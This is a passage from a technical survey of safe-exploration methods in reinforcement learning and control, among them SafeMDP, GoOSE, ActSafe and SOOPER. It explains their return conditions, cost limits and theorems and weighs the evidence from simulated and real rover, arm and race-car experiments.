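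Confining an agent to a safe set requires starting from settings known to be safe, and it can put good settings out of reach. A weight is therefore more practical when a mistake only wastes a reading, as with a saturated sensor. Designers can also use both. For example, SOOPER, a reinforcement-learning method, adds weighted curiosity bonuses but restricts the agent to safe policies.

### Variance-seeking behind a safety filter

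*Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues, May 2026) describes a process-control method meant to seek out uncertainty while limiting where the system may go. The method starts with a rough linear model of an industrial process and a controller that stabilises it. A Gaussian process learns what the linear model leaves out. At each step, a filter considers only control inputs that will shrink a measure of distance from the stable operating point, even under the worst error within the model's intervals, and picks the one closest to the trusted controller's input.

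The researchers add a reward for uncertainty to the filter's calculation, but for simplicity they hold it constant within each step. A constant doesn't affect which input is best, so this reward can't produce exploration. In the simulations, exploration came from the choice of target states, which took uncertainty into account.

In a simulated system with two state variables, the number of certified states grew by 27.7 percent over 12 rounds, with no violations. In a second simulation, the controller had to keep the water in three connected tanks between 45 and 87 percent of capacity. Without the filter, the level in one tank briefly fell to 44.8 percent, but with it all levels stayed within the limits for about 2,000 simulated seconds.

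However, if no input passes the filter's safety test, the program relaxes the test and adds a penalty for doing so. The theorem applies only when the test is not relaxed. The model's uncertainty estimates were also unreliable at first. During the first three rounds in the two-variable system, intervals that should have contained 95 percent of test points contained 37 percent. No violation occurred even then, which suggests that the simulated task left a generous margin for error.

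## Exploring terrain without getting stuck

On the dial, and in most of the tuning experiments, the agent could go from any setting to any other. A rover has to drive to each new place, and it may reach a safe place that it cannot safely leave. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, compare this to skiing, where a careful skier avoids a valley with no lift back up.

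A Markov decision process is a model in which an agent moves between states, and the next state depends only on the present state and the chosen action. Most methods for exploring such processes have strong guarantees, but these rely on the environment being ergodic, meaning that the agent can undo every mistake. Moldovan and Abbeel object that researchers treat this assumption as a harmless technicality, although most physical systems would break before they had explored much.

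### A way home

Moldovan and Abbeel imagine that an operator may recall the agent at any moment. They call a policy δ-safe if

probability of getting home from wherever the recall finds the agent ≥ δ

where the probability is an average over all the environments the agent considers possible. For a robot helicopter that is learning to fly, getting home means landing safely.

They reject several simpler definitions. One would give the agent a list of safe states and actions, but risk also depends on how often the agent repeats an action. If each crossing carries a 1 percent risk of a fall, one crossing may be acceptable, but the risk of at least one fall in 500 crossings is over 99 percent. Another would require only that a way back exists. Suppose an agent knows that one of two doors leads home and the other into a pit, but not which is which. A way back exists, but the agent can't rely on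 finding it.

Planning with an average of the possible environments is also unsafe. Suppose a gate is equally likely to be always open or always locked. An agent then has a 50 percent chance of never getting through, but if it plans with the average, it treats the gate as opening half the time and expects to get through after a few tries.

Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that is quick to check. It never accepts an unsafe policy, but it may reject safe ones. In one small test, the way back from a square was blocked for one of the five possible heights of a neighbouring square. Under the stricter condition, this 20 percent risk counted as 40 percent, so the agent entered the square only when δ was 0.6 or lower.

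The condition works with any exploration method that adds a bonus to the reward, as many curious agents do. The agent maximises reward plus bonus, but only among policies that meet the condition.

Moldovan and Abbeel tested this on a map of a 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars, divided into squares 20 metres wide. The simulated rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of no more than 5 degrees, so craters were easy to enter and hard to leave. It could measure heights from a distance, but less accurately when they were farther away, and its bonus approximated information gain. The table shows how much the entropy of its height map fell over 15,000 steps.

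| Required probability of return | Fall in entropy |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| None | 3,214 |

The unrestricted rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. In the SafeOpt experiments, by contrast, GP-UCB could continue after a violation, so ignoring safety helped it find better settings. When a mistake ends the exploration, a safety limit can help the agent learn more.

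A looser limit let the rover learn even more, but at a higher risk. The limit applies to each plan separately. The agent replans after every step, treating its current position as home, so the risk over a whole journey can exceed 2 percent even when δ is 0.98. Planning at that level took about six seconds per step, or roughly a day of computing for the full run.

### SafeMDP

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) made the problem easier by separating danger from movement. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, starts with an exact model of where each action leads and, like SafeOpt, uses a Gaussian process to learn how safe each state is.

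SafeMDP adds a state to its safe set only if the state meets three conditions:

- The state passes SafeOpt's certification test.
- The agent can reach it in one step from the existing safe set.
- The agent can get from it back to the existing safe set by passing only through certified states.

The last condition is called returnability. The algorithm checks it by working backwards from the existing safe set. It marks every certified state from which a single action leads into that set, then every certified state from which a single action leads to a marked one, and so on until it finds no more.

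Suppose a robot explores five places on a hillside: a camp, a path, a ledge, a gully and a meadow. It can walk between the camp and the path in both directions. From the path it can drop onto the ledge, but it can't climb back up. The only way off the ledge is down the gully, which leads to the camp and the meadow. The meadow also leads to the camp. The safety threshold is 0, and the safe set so far consists of the camp and the path.

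| Place | Plausible safety values | Certified | One step from the safe set | Certified way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camp | 0.9 to 1.3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Path | 0.6 to 1.0 | yes | yes | yes |
| Ledge | 0.4 to 1.2 | yes | yes | no |
| Gully | −0.4 to 0.8 | no | no | yes |
| Meadow | 0.2 to 1.6 | yes | no | yes |

SafeOpt's test alone would let the robot drop onto the ledge, because even the worst plausible value there is well above the threshold. SafeMDP keeps the robot off the ledge because, once there, it would have to stay forever or risk the gully.

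The exclusion may be temporary. Suppose the path runs above the gully, and further readings from the path raise the gully's lowest plausible value to 0.1. The ledge now has a certified way back, so SafeMDP adds it. In the next round it adds the gully, which is one step from the ledge, and in the round after that it adds the meadow. If the gully is unsafe, the ledge and the meadow stay permanently excluded.

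SafeMDP takes the shortest safe path to the most uncertain expander and measures there. The next target may be far away, so the agent can spend much of its time travelling.

The main theorem makes the same assumptions as SafeOpt's, and also assumes that the agent can travel between any two states of the safe seed without leaving it. With probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the accepted probability of failure, the agent never visits an unsafe state, and after a limited number of measurements it has found everything it could safely reach and return from, to within the chosen accuracy. The agent may never find out what lies beyond the gully, so it gives up eventual optimality, and the destruction theorem therefore does not apply to it.

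### At the edge of a Martian crater

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on terrain data with one-metre resolution from HiRISE, a camera that orbits Mars. The simulated rover was modelled on the Mars Science Laboratory, which can drive about 20 metres before new instructions arrive from Earth. It explored an area of 120 by 70 metres, one metre at a time. The area contained a hill the rover couldn't climb and a crater it couldn't leave if it entered.

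The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees. The safety threshold was 25 degrees, so a certified move could gain at most 0.47 metres of height, below the rover's limit of 0.58 metres. Safety applied to moves rather than places, because the same slope may be safe to go down but unsafe to go up. Each method ran for 525 rounds or until it first attempted an unsafe move.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
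| SafeMDP | Explored over 80 percent of the safely reachable area and stayed out of the crater |
| SafeMDP without expanders | Stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area |
| SafeMDP without the return condition | Soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target |
| Exploration without the slope limit | Crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move |
| Random moves | Attempted an unsafe move after some exploration |

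The comparison shows what each part of the algorithm contributes, but it covers only one area. The theorem doesn't apply to this run because Turchetta and colleagues fixed β at 2, which is meant to keep each round safe but not the whole run. They also had to tune the Gaussian process to get both safety and useful exploration. A rover in unknown terrain would need suitable values before it set off.

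The slope limit is a matter of judgement. Moldovan and Abbeel based their model on the same rover but only let it climb slopes of up to 5 degrees, the steepest it could manage without slipping.

### GoOSE as a fence around another explorer

SafeMDP tries to map everything it can safely reach, even if the agent only needs to cross the area. GoOSE, a 2019 add-on by Turchetta et al., checks another algorithm's suggestions and tests safety only when a suggestion requires it.

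GoOSE keeps two sets of states. The pessimistic set contains the states that are safe, reachable and returnable even in the worst plausible case. The optimistic set contains those that might still qualify in the best plausible case. A separate algorithm, which can be any unsafe explorer, suggests a state from the optimistic set. If the state is also in the pessimistic set, the agent may go there at once. If not, GoOSE looks for uncertified states that would help open a route to it, and takes measurements at safe places to try to certify them. It continues until it has either certified the suggested state or ruled it out. If it rules the state out, the other algorithm suggests another.

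On the hillside, GoOSE needs no new measurements if the explorer suggests the path. If the explorer suggests the meadow, GoOSE must first check whether the gully is safe, so it sends the robot to the part of the path where a reading would reveal most about the gully. If the gully's highest plausible value falls below 0, the meadow drops out of the optimistic set and the explorer must choose something else. If the gully proves safe, GoOSE adds the ledge, the gully and the meadow in a single round, because it repeats the expansion until nothing changes.

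Turchetta et al. prove that GoOSE is safe with high probability under assumptions like SafeMDP's, and that in the worst case it needs no more measurements than full exploration would. If the explorer's choices depend only on its observations, it also ends up visiting the same states as it would if it had been given a suitable safe set at the start, and the only drawback is that it needs extra safety measurements.

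This makes GoOSE a natural way to limit where a curious agent goes. The agent could suggest whichever state it expected to be most novel or informative, and GoOSE would determine whether it could go there. A designer wouldn't have to change the curiosity reward or balance it against a penalty. But GoOSE needs a finite list of states, a map of the moves between them and a measurable safety value, none of which is readily available to an agent that learns from a game's pixels.

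Turchetta et al. tested GoOSE on terrain tasks in which the agent had to find a safe route to a fixed destination. They didn't test it with a curiosity reward. In 800 artificial grid worlds, SafeMDP needed about 2.5 times as many measurements as GoOSE to find a first route. On 64 tasks from 16 places on Mars, GoOSE needed 30 percent as many measurements as SafeMDP, and its travel cost was 12.7 percent of SafeMDP's.

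SafeMDP can't take a destination into account, so these savings come largely from having one. A curious agent may save much less. If its goal is to see everything, GoOSE has to test everything and loses most of its advantage.

### Slips and faults

SafeMDP and GoOSE assume that every move goes as planned, but a real rover may skid. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends GoOSE to random movements with known probabilities. Its method, S.S. Explorer, changes the conditions for reaching a state and returning from it.

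The agent may move into a new state only if every state it might land in is certified and returnable. If a robot walking from the camp to the path had a small chance of slipping onto the ledge, S.S. Explorer would forbid the walk, even though the path itself is safe.

To return, the agent only needs an action that has some chance of bringing it closer and no chance of taking it outside the returnable states. If a step succeeds 35 percent of the time and otherwise leaves the robot where it was, the robot needs about three tries on average. The chance that ten tries all fail is about 1.3 percent, and it shrinks further with more tries. In a finite environment, the agent therefore gets back with probability 1, although nobody can say in advance how long it will take.

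Shinde and colleagues compared S.S. Explorer with a version of GoOSE that could check its next intended state and replan. In the grid test, the robot moved as intended only 35 percent of the time and otherwise went diagonally to one side.

| Task | Runs per method | GoOSE version: reached goal | GoOSE version: broke safety limit | S.S. Explorer: reached goal | S.S. Explorer: broke safety limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
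| Grid | 80 | 35% | 65% | 100% | 0% |
| Continuous terrain | 425 | 42% | 50% | 70% | 7% |
| Pushing objects | 55 | 36% | 51% | 76% | 0% |

On continuous terrain, S.S. Explorer drops the return condition because complicated sets of states are hard to track there. The agent still checks that each state it moves to is safe, but it can get stuck. In 23 percent of runs, it neither reached the goal nor broke the limit. A variant that lowers its safety margin whenever it runs out of options reached the goal in 88 percent of runs and broke the limit in 10 percent. Shinde and colleagues attribute the violations and failures mainly to poorly chosen Gaussian process settings.

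The guaranteed return in the grid version also requires a limit on what can go wrong. *Recovery Policies for Safe Exploration of Lunar* (2023) considers a solar-powered rover with no such limit. Faults occur at a known average rate, and a long enough run of them can exceed any fixed safety margin. If a rover can survive three faults on its way back and has one on average, the chance of four or more is about 1.9 percent, assuming the faults are independent. The researchers therefore look for the policy most likely to bring the rover to a safe region, which is closer to Moldovan and Abbeel's requirement than to a guaranteed return.

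### Pushing unknown objects

In the object task, a simulated robot arm had to get across a table by pushing containers that looked identical but differed in weight and balance. Tipping a container by more than about 18 degrees counted as unsafe. The robot didn't know how each container would react, so S.S. Explorer treated the reactions as random movement.

A container moves when the robot pushes it, so earlier readings tied to fixed table positions would become useless. Shinde and colleagues therefore recorded the robot's position relative to each container. If pushing a container near its left edge tipped it slightly, that reading still applies after the container has moved. With several containers, the robot may go only where it is safe with respect to all of them. This shared safe set can shrink as the containers move and leave the robot no safe path back, so the guarantee of return is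 lost here too.

The table shows results for the more cautious of two assumptions about how random the movement was. When the movement was assumed to be less random, the arm succeeded in 82 percent of runs but tipped a container too far in 4 percent.

The researchers also tested a real arm on Pringles cans weighted with rocks and packing foam. In both arrangements they show, the arm reached the other side without tipping a can too far. An arm that went straight for the goal knocked cans over. This is encouraging evidence that the approach works outside a simulator, but two arrangements are too few to establish a failure rate.

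### Cutting the computing cost

A rover has little computing power, and the work of updating a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of readings, so doubling the readings takes about eight times the work. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) replace the Gaussian process with a local average. Their algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, estimates each square's safety from readings within a fixed distance λ. It stores running totals for every square, so a new reading changes only the totals nearby, and the work per reading stays constant.

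The estimate is off by at most

L × λ + (a noise term that shrinks as readings accumulate)

with high probability, where L is the Lipschitz constant. The first term allows for the difference between a square and its neighbours, and no amount of data removes it. In the researchers' artificial 20-by-20 grid, L was 0.08 and λ was 1. With their noise level and an accepted failure probability of 5 percent, the possible error is about 0.33 after one nearby reading and 0.10 after a hundred, and it never falls below 0.08. The proof requires no bound on the RKHS norm, but it does require a correct Lipschitz constant.

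On a 40-by-40 grid of Martian terrain, CoLSafe-MDP finished exploring in 0.79 seconds without a violation. A Gaussian-process method took 10.73 seconds and had one violation. Murali and colleagues also report that CoLSafe-MDP certified nearly three times as many safe states, but that comparison is doubtful. The reported count of 1,979 is higher than the grid's 1,600 squares, and the Gaussian-process method was set to stop expanding its safe set early.

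CoLSafe-MDP saves computing time, but Murali and colleagues acknowledge that it expands its safe set more cautiously and needs more readings. For a rover that has to drive to each measurement, the extra travel could matter more than the saved computing time.

### What the explorer must know in advance

All these methods need a good model of movement, because an agent can't check for a way back without knowing where its actions lead. Moldovan and Abbeel allow for uncertainty about where actions lead, but the agent must start with probabilities for the possible environments. SafeMDP, GoOSE and CoLSafe-MDP need the exact result of every action, and S.S. Explorer needs the probabilities of the possible results. *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2019) doesn't need this information beforehand, but Turchetta et al. note that it assumes noise-free observations.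 Other methods learn how a system moves while keeping it safe.

The agent must also be able to judge a place from readings taken elsewhere. This works for slopes because a rover can measure the height of the ground, which usually changes gradually. But soft sand on level ground would pass a test of slope alone, and so would the route back across it.

Most of these methods assume that dangers stay the same. SafeMDP never removes a state from its safe set, so if water later filled the gully, the algorithm would still treat it as the way off the ledge. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety* addresses this with a Gaussian process that covers time as well as place, and limits the probability that the agent enters a state that has become unsafe.

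## Curiosity rewards confined to safe policies

The terrain explorers mostly knew where each move would take them but had to learn which places were dangerous. With a robot arm or a fast car, an engineer can usually define harm, such as hitting an obstacle, but can't predict exactly how the machine will respond to its controls. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that explores these responses out of curiosity but may use only policies whose expected harm stays within a limit.

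### Rewards and costs

The agent works in a constrained Markov decision process, in which each step brings a cost as well as a reward. Its task is to

maximise expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ d

where d is the safety threshold. The totals cover an episode of T steps, after which the agent goes back to the start. In a navigation task, for example, each collision might cost 1. Because the cost has its own limit, no amount of reward can make up for exceeding it.

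The limit applies to the average cost across episodes, not to the cost of each episode. Suppose the limit d is 25 and a policy has a cost of 0 in 19 episodes out of 20 and 400 in the other. Its average cost is 20, so it counts as safe.

### How ActSafe chooses a policy

ActSafe builds on OPAX, a curious agent with no safety limit, which Sukhija, Treven and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems*. OPAX tries to learn a machine's behaviour well enough to perform many tasks later. It has to run a policy and learn from the states it passes through, whereas the operator of the dial could choose where to take each reading.

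OPAX's model predicts the next state from the current state and action, with a standard deviation for each number that describes the state. The curiosity reward for a step is the sum, over those numbers, of

ln( 1 + variance / σ² )

where σ² is the noise variance. Apart from a factor of one half, this is the formula for expected information gain on the dial. Sukhija and colleagues prove that half the total over an episode is an upper limit on what the agent can learn from it.

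ActSafe uses a simpler reward, the overall size of the standard deviations. At each step the model gives a range for the next state, and any description of the machine that stays within all these ranges counts as plausible. For each policy, the agent considers the highest expected cost under any plausible model. It rejects the policy if this cost could exceed d. Among the remaining policies, it runs the one that maximises

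expected value of [ u(s₀, a₀) + u(s₁, a₁) + … ]

where u(s, a) is the model's uncertainty about what action a will do in state s. The agent also picks the plausible model that makes this sum largest. It therefore plans with two models at once, the most informative one for curiosity and the most harmful one for safety. After a set number of episodes, it stops exploring and maximises the task reward within the same cost limit.

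For example, suppose a warehouse robot may have at most 5 expected collisions per episode.

| Policy | Expected collisions, plausible range | Total uncertainty | Range after one episode at medium speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0 to 1 | 2 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Medium | 1 to 4 | 6 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| Fast | 1 to 9 | 11 | 2 to 4.5 |

OPAX would have the robot drive fast, because that policy has the highest uncertainty. ActSafe has it drive at medium speed, since driving fast could cause up to 9 collisions. At medium speed, the robot learns how well it brakes and turns, which also narrows the range of possible collision counts for driving fast. The worst case for driving fast drops to 4.5 collisions, which is low enough for ActSafe to use that policy.

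### Why curiosity enlarges the safe set

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the novelty reward drew the agent back to a skull. ActSafe's curiosity reward has a useful side effect, which follows from an inequality in the proof by As and colleagues. With high probability, for any policy and any plausible model,

| cost under that model − true cost | ≤ K × expected total uncertainty

where K depends on the length of the episode, the highest possible cost per step, the noise and the width of the ranges. The right-hand side is proportional to what the curiosity reward adds up. The policies that interest the agent most are therefore those whose worst-case cost may be furthest above their true cost. Running such a policy reduces this gap, so the agent can certify more policies as safe.

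An agent that seeks only task reward may miss this opportunity. If the warehouse robot earned more at slow speed than at medium speed, it would keep driving slowly and never learn that driving fast is safe, even if driving fast would earn the most. Safe-UCB sometimes got stuck for a similar reason.

However, ActSafe's curiosity reward covers uncertainty about the machine in general, so the algorithm may spend episodes on uncertainty that has no bearing on which policies are safe. ISE was designed to avoid this waste.

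### The theorem

The formal version of ActSafe begins with a safe seed of policies. It adds a policy π if some policy π′ already in the safe set satisfies

worst-case cost of π′ + D(π, π′) ≤ d

where D limits how much the costs of the two policies can differ. This is SafeOpt's certification test applied to whole policies.

The proof assumes that the reward and cost functions are known, that the cost and the machine's response are Lipschitz continuous with known constants, and that the noise is Gaussian. It also requires an upper bound on the RKHS norm of the machine's response, which is as hard to supply here as it is for SafeOpt. Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the agent runs has an expected cost of at most d.

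The theorem also says how long the agent must explore before it can find a policy within ε of the best one in the reachable safe set. The required number of episodes n satisfies

n / (γ × β⁴) ≥ C × (H + 1) × T⁶ / ε²

where γ is the most information the agent could gather in that time, β sets the width of the ranges, H is the number of expansions, and C collects the remaining constants. Doubling the length of an episode multiplies the right-hand side by 64.

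The distance D is also very conservative. Suppose an episode has 1,000 steps, the highest cost per step is 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the Lipschitz constant of the machine's response is 1. Two policies whose actions differ by 0.001 at every step are then about 10,000 apart, while the cost limit in one of the main experiments was 25. As and colleagues acknowledge that the version using D is hard to implement. Their practical version drops D and requires each policy's worst-case cost to be at most d. This version is still safe if the true machine is among the plausible models.

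### Ten episodes with and without pessimism

The first experiments used Gaussian processes and two simulated machines: a pendulum with a speed limit and a cart that had to swing a pole upright without moving too far sideways. Each agent explored for ten episodes without a task. The researchers then gave it the task, and it planned a solution with the model it had learned.

ActSafe incurred no safety cost while exploring, but OPAX did. A version of ActSafe with the same curiosity reward and cost limit also incurred cost when it planned with the average prediction instead of the worst case, so planning for the worst case explains the difference. On the pendulum, ActSafe and OPAX both covered the range of angles and speeds well, but only OPAX exceeded the speed limit.

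ActSafe earned less reward on the tasks than the two unsafe agents. In these experiments, it only approximated the worst case, by simulating a limited number of possible outcomes for each plan and taking the highest cost among them. It also discouraged violations with a large penalty instead of excluding them. The zero-cost result is therefore good evidence for worst-case planning but not a direct test of the theorem.

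### Learning from images

A second set of experiments used Safety Gym, a collection of simulated navigation tasks with obstacles. The agent saw only camera images and had to reach a goal, press buttons or push a box. Its policy had 750,000 parameters, compared with the two or three that SafeOpt usually tunes. The cost limit was 25 per episode of 1,000 steps.

As and colleagues compared ActSafe with three established methods, LAMBDA, BSRP-Lag and CPO, which do not guarantee safety during training. Across ten runs per task, ActSafe had far fewer safety violations on all three tasks. It earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA.

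The researchers also made the rewards sparse to test whether curiosity helped. ActSafe did much better than an agent that pursued only the task reward, and it exceeded the cost limit only once, in the goal-reaching task. On a cart-and-pole task with sparse rewards, it also beat an agent that added an uncertainty bonus to the task reward.

Confinement made learning faster in one case. ActSafe learned the sparse cart-and-pole task after a million steps of exploration, while OPAX failed after a million and succeeded after 1.25 million. ActSafe had a smaller region to explore, and OPAX spent part of its time on unsafe states that didn't help with the task. Moldovan and Abbeel's Mars rover also learned more with a safety limit, but for a different reason.

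### What the image-based version leaves unprotected

Because a neural network with random initial weights cannot predict which actions are dangerous, As and colleagues gave every agent a warm-up period of 200,000 steps without enforcing the cost limit. The warm-up was only 4 percent of the training steps, but it lasted 200 full episodes, enough to wreck a real robot many times over. They suggest collecting this data under supervision.

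The agent can also train in a simulator first. In one test, it trained for 300,000 steps in one version of a simulated task, then moved to another version with different motors or floor friction. Pessimism was crucial for staying within the limit after the change, though it sometimes reduced the reward. Both versions were simulated, so the test is weak evidence of how large a difference the agent could handle on a real machine.

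After the warm-up, a small group of neural networks replaces the Gaussian process. Each network predicts what will happen next, and the disagreement between them is the measure of uncertainty. This model is not guaranteed to be calibrated, since networks trained on similar data can agree and all be wrong. A policy would then look both safer and less interesting than it is. The agent might avoid that policy during exploration because its curiosity reward is low, but it would lose that reason once it began to pursue the task reward.

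The program also doesn't search for the worst plausible model. It adds a penalty to the cost at each step:

cost + λ × disagreement

The theory gives a value of λ that would make this estimate cautious enough, but the researchers treated λ as a setting to tune. Suppose the disagreement is 0.1 at every step of a 1,000-step episode. With λ at 0.1, the penalty totals 10, which leaves 15 of the 25 allowed for actual harm. With λ at 1, the penalty totals 100, so the agent would reject the policy even if it never hit anything.

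Safety also depended on the optimiser, the procedure that searches for a policy. ActSafe uses one whose penalty grows rapidly as a policy approaches the limit. When As and colleagues replaced it with a more common optimiser, the agent broke the limit during training, even though the definition of a safe policy had not changed.

ActSafe limits only the harms that someone has written into its cost function. Safety Gym counts collisions automatically, but someone would have to specify many more harms for a robot in a home.

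### A minimum amount of information

ActSafe has to stop exploring at some point and begin the task, and the right moment is hard to know in advance. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, remove the separate exploration phase. Their agent, SBSRL, maximises task reward on the condition that each episode is expected to be informative enough:

total uncertainty along the path ≥ a chosen minimum

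If the best policy for the task already meets this condition, the agent runs it. If not, it chooses a more informative policy. When no safe policy can meet the minimum, there is little left to learn and the agent stops exploring. On the simulated pendulum, SBSRL reached a good policy faster than versions of ActSafe that explored for three or five episodes first.

Vignola and colleagues also criticise ActSafe because its approximation of the worst case loses the original guarantee. SBSRL draws a number of random models of the machine and requires the policy to stay below the cost limit by a margin under all of them. With enough models, at least one is very likely to be close to the real machine, and the margin covers the remaining difference.

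For a machine with two state variables, an RKHS norm bound of 3 and an accepted failure probability of 5 percent, Vignola and colleagues' formula requires at least 24,000 models, and more if one of them has to be very close to the truth. Their experiments used only 30, so the theorem doesn't cover them. The simulated machines still stayed within the limit, so the formula is probably very cautious. They also describe a version for larger problems that uses five neural networks, and they say the theorems don't apply to it.

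### SOOPER

In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) raise another objection to a separate exploration phase: the agent may perform arbitrarily badly at its task until that phase ends. Two-phase methods are still in use, and the CoLSafe-MDP algorithm of Murali and colleagues also explores until its uncertainty is low before it seeks reward. SOOPER, the agent that Wendl and colleagues propose, explores and seeks reward from the beginning.

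SOOPER starts with a prior policy that is safe but performs poorly. This might come from a simulator or from old data. A second policy, which the agent improves as it learns, proposes the actions. Before carrying one out, the agent checks that

cost so far + pessimistic estimate of the cost to come < d

The estimate assumes that the agent takes the proposed action and then follows the prior policy. It includes a penalty for model uncertainty, and the full formula also discounts later costs. If the total reaches d, the agent follows the prior policy instead of taking the proposed action.

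Suppose a car has a cost limit of 10 and has already incurred 4. The next proposed action is to pass close to an obstacle. If the pessimistic estimate of the cost of this action and everything after it is 5, the total is 9, so the car may go ahead. If the estimate is 7, the total is 11, so the prior policy takes over.

The rule lets the agent try actions the prior policy would never take, as long as the prior policy could still finish the episode within the limit. GoSafe used a backup controller in much the same way but could not handle a limit on total cost. SOOPER can handle one because it tracks the cost so far.

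To improve the second policy, the agent plans in a learned simulation. It maximises the discounted sum of

task reward + (λ₁ + λ₂) × uncertainty

The weight λ₁ rewards looking for better ways to do the task, and λ₂ rewards enlarging the set of safe policies. Both multiply the same uncertainty, so together they act as a single curiosity weight.

A simulated episode ends as soon as the prior policy would have to step in. The agent then receives a low estimate of the reward that the prior policy would earn from there, so it learns to avoid triggering this intervention whenever it can earn more on its own. When Wendl and colleagues removed this feature, the agent continued to incur high costs in two of the tasks.

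A curiosity weight alone doesn't rule out any action, as the reactor example showed. SOOPER uses its switching rule to rule out actions, and its safety theorem holds for any policy the planner proposes, regardless of the weight. In tests on the cart and pole, the weight affected how much reward the agent lost while learning. The agent failed to enlarge its safe set when the weight was too low and spent too long exploring when the weight was too high.

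### SOOPER's guarantee and results

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SOOPER stays within the cost limit in every episode. They also prove that its total shortfall in reward over N episodes, compared with the best safe policy, grows at most at the rate

√N × Γ^(7/2)

where Γ is the most information the agent could gather. If Γ grows slowly enough, the average shortfall per episode tends to zero. Apart from Γ, the square root means that 100 times as many episodes bring only 10 times the total shortfall. ActSafe's theorem says nothing about reward during exploration.

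The theorem assumes a calibrated model, known Lipschitz constants, a bound on the RKHS norm, and a prior policy with a low expected cost from every state, not only the starting state. The last condition is hard to meet with a policy trained in a simulator, because the second policy may lead the machine into states where nobody has tested the prior one.

In practice, SOOPER also uses a group of neural networks. The researchers tested it on five simulated tasks, with prior policies trained on slightly different versions of the machines. SOOPER was the only method that stayed within the cost limit on all five. On each task, it earned at least as much reward as any other method that stayed within the limit.

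Another test compared two fallbacks, the prior policy and braking alone. The agent had to reach a goal half the size of the one the prior policy had trained on. With only braking, it stayed within the limit but learned more slowly. Agents that did not start from the prior policy failed to learn the task within 200 episodes. Much of SOOPER's speed therefore comes from the prior policy its designers supply.

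### A real race car

Wendl and colleagues also trained SOOPER on a remote-controlled race car that receives new commands 60 times a second. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Its prior policy came from a physics simulator that did not match the real car exactly. Over five repetitions, SOOPER roughly doubled the prior policy's reward, and its average cost stayed within the limit throughout training. In a second experiment, the researchers trained the prior policy on about ten minutes of driving data instead, and the car again improved without exceeding the cost limit.

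This is some of the best evidence that a curiosity bonus can operate on a physical machine without causing serious harm. But the limit applied mainly to the kinetic energy lost in collisions, so a gentle touch counted for little, and the car could hit a tyre and still stay within the limit. The results are also averages over five runs, which could hide an occasional hard crash.

Vignola and colleagues tested SBSRL on the same kind of car, with a limit that explicitly allowed minor contacts. They started with 25,000 recorded steps from a safe policy and trained for 75 episodes in each of three runs. The car stayed within the limit and improved on its initial policy. A version that used only its networks' average prediction had higher safety costs. In simulated tasks, SBSRL also stayed within the limit and earned more reward than SOOPER.

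All these agents depend on resets. After each episode, someone puts the car back at the start, so the agent never has to get itself out of a bad position. Wendl and colleagues and Vignola and colleagues both name learning without resets as an open problem. An agent without resets would need something like SafeMDP's return condition as well as a limit on cost.

### Where the expansion stops

A better model lets an agent certify more actions as safe, and trying those actions improves the model further. In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) ask where this process ends. They require a guarantee that the agent will never enter an unsafe state, which is stricter than ActSafe's limit on average cost.

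The feasible zone is a set of state-action pairs in which each state is safe and each action leads to a state from which the agent can continue safely. A cart at position 18 that moves 5 units per step towards a wall at 20 has not hit the wall yet, but no action can stop it in time, so the zone contains no pair with that state.

The method alternates between two calculations. The first finds the largest feasible zone under the current model, a list of every next state that each action might lead to. The second updates the model by assuming that the agent tries every action in the zone. The model then contains the exact result of each action inside the zone, and a Lipschitz constant rules out some of the possible results outside it. For example, if an action takes the cart to position 5 and the constant is 2, a state and action at distance 1 from the original pair must lead to a state within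 2 of position 5.

Yang and colleagues prove that the zone never shrinks and the model's uncertainty never grows. With a finite number of states and actions, the process must reach an equilibrium, where the model can't support a larger zone and exploring the current one no longer improves the model. The machine with eleven settings reached this equilibrium at setting 5. They also prove that the zone can't expand without some assumption connecting its inside to its outside.

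In three small simulated tasks, the method never broke a safety limit. It found the entire true feasible zone for a cart on a line, 95.78 percent of it for a unicycle avoiding an obstacle, and only about 52 percent for a pendulum. Yang and colleagues can't tell how much of the pendulum shortfall is unavoidable. The equilibrium may be smaller than the true zone, or the program may have stopped early because it approximates a calculation too hard to do exactly.

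The cart also shows how abruptly a slightly pessimistic assumption can stop exploration. Its true Lipschitz constant is about 1.73.

| Assumed Lipschitz constant | Rounds before expansion stopped | Share of true zone found |
|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 8 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
| 2.50 | 1 | 0.84% |

Part of this sharp drop may be due to the coarse grid, on which positions and speeds are whole numbers. But the amount of initial knowledge had a similar effect. The agent found the whole zone when it began with an exact model of a radius-2 region around the centre, but only 0.44 percent of it when the radius was 1. With the smaller radius, a curious agent would soon run out of things to learn, although it would still be barred from nearly everything it could safely do.

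Even when the agent found the whole zone, its model remained uncertain about actions outside it, with an average of 5.6 surplus possibilities per action. A confined agent can therefore finish exploring without learning exactly what its forbidden actions would do.

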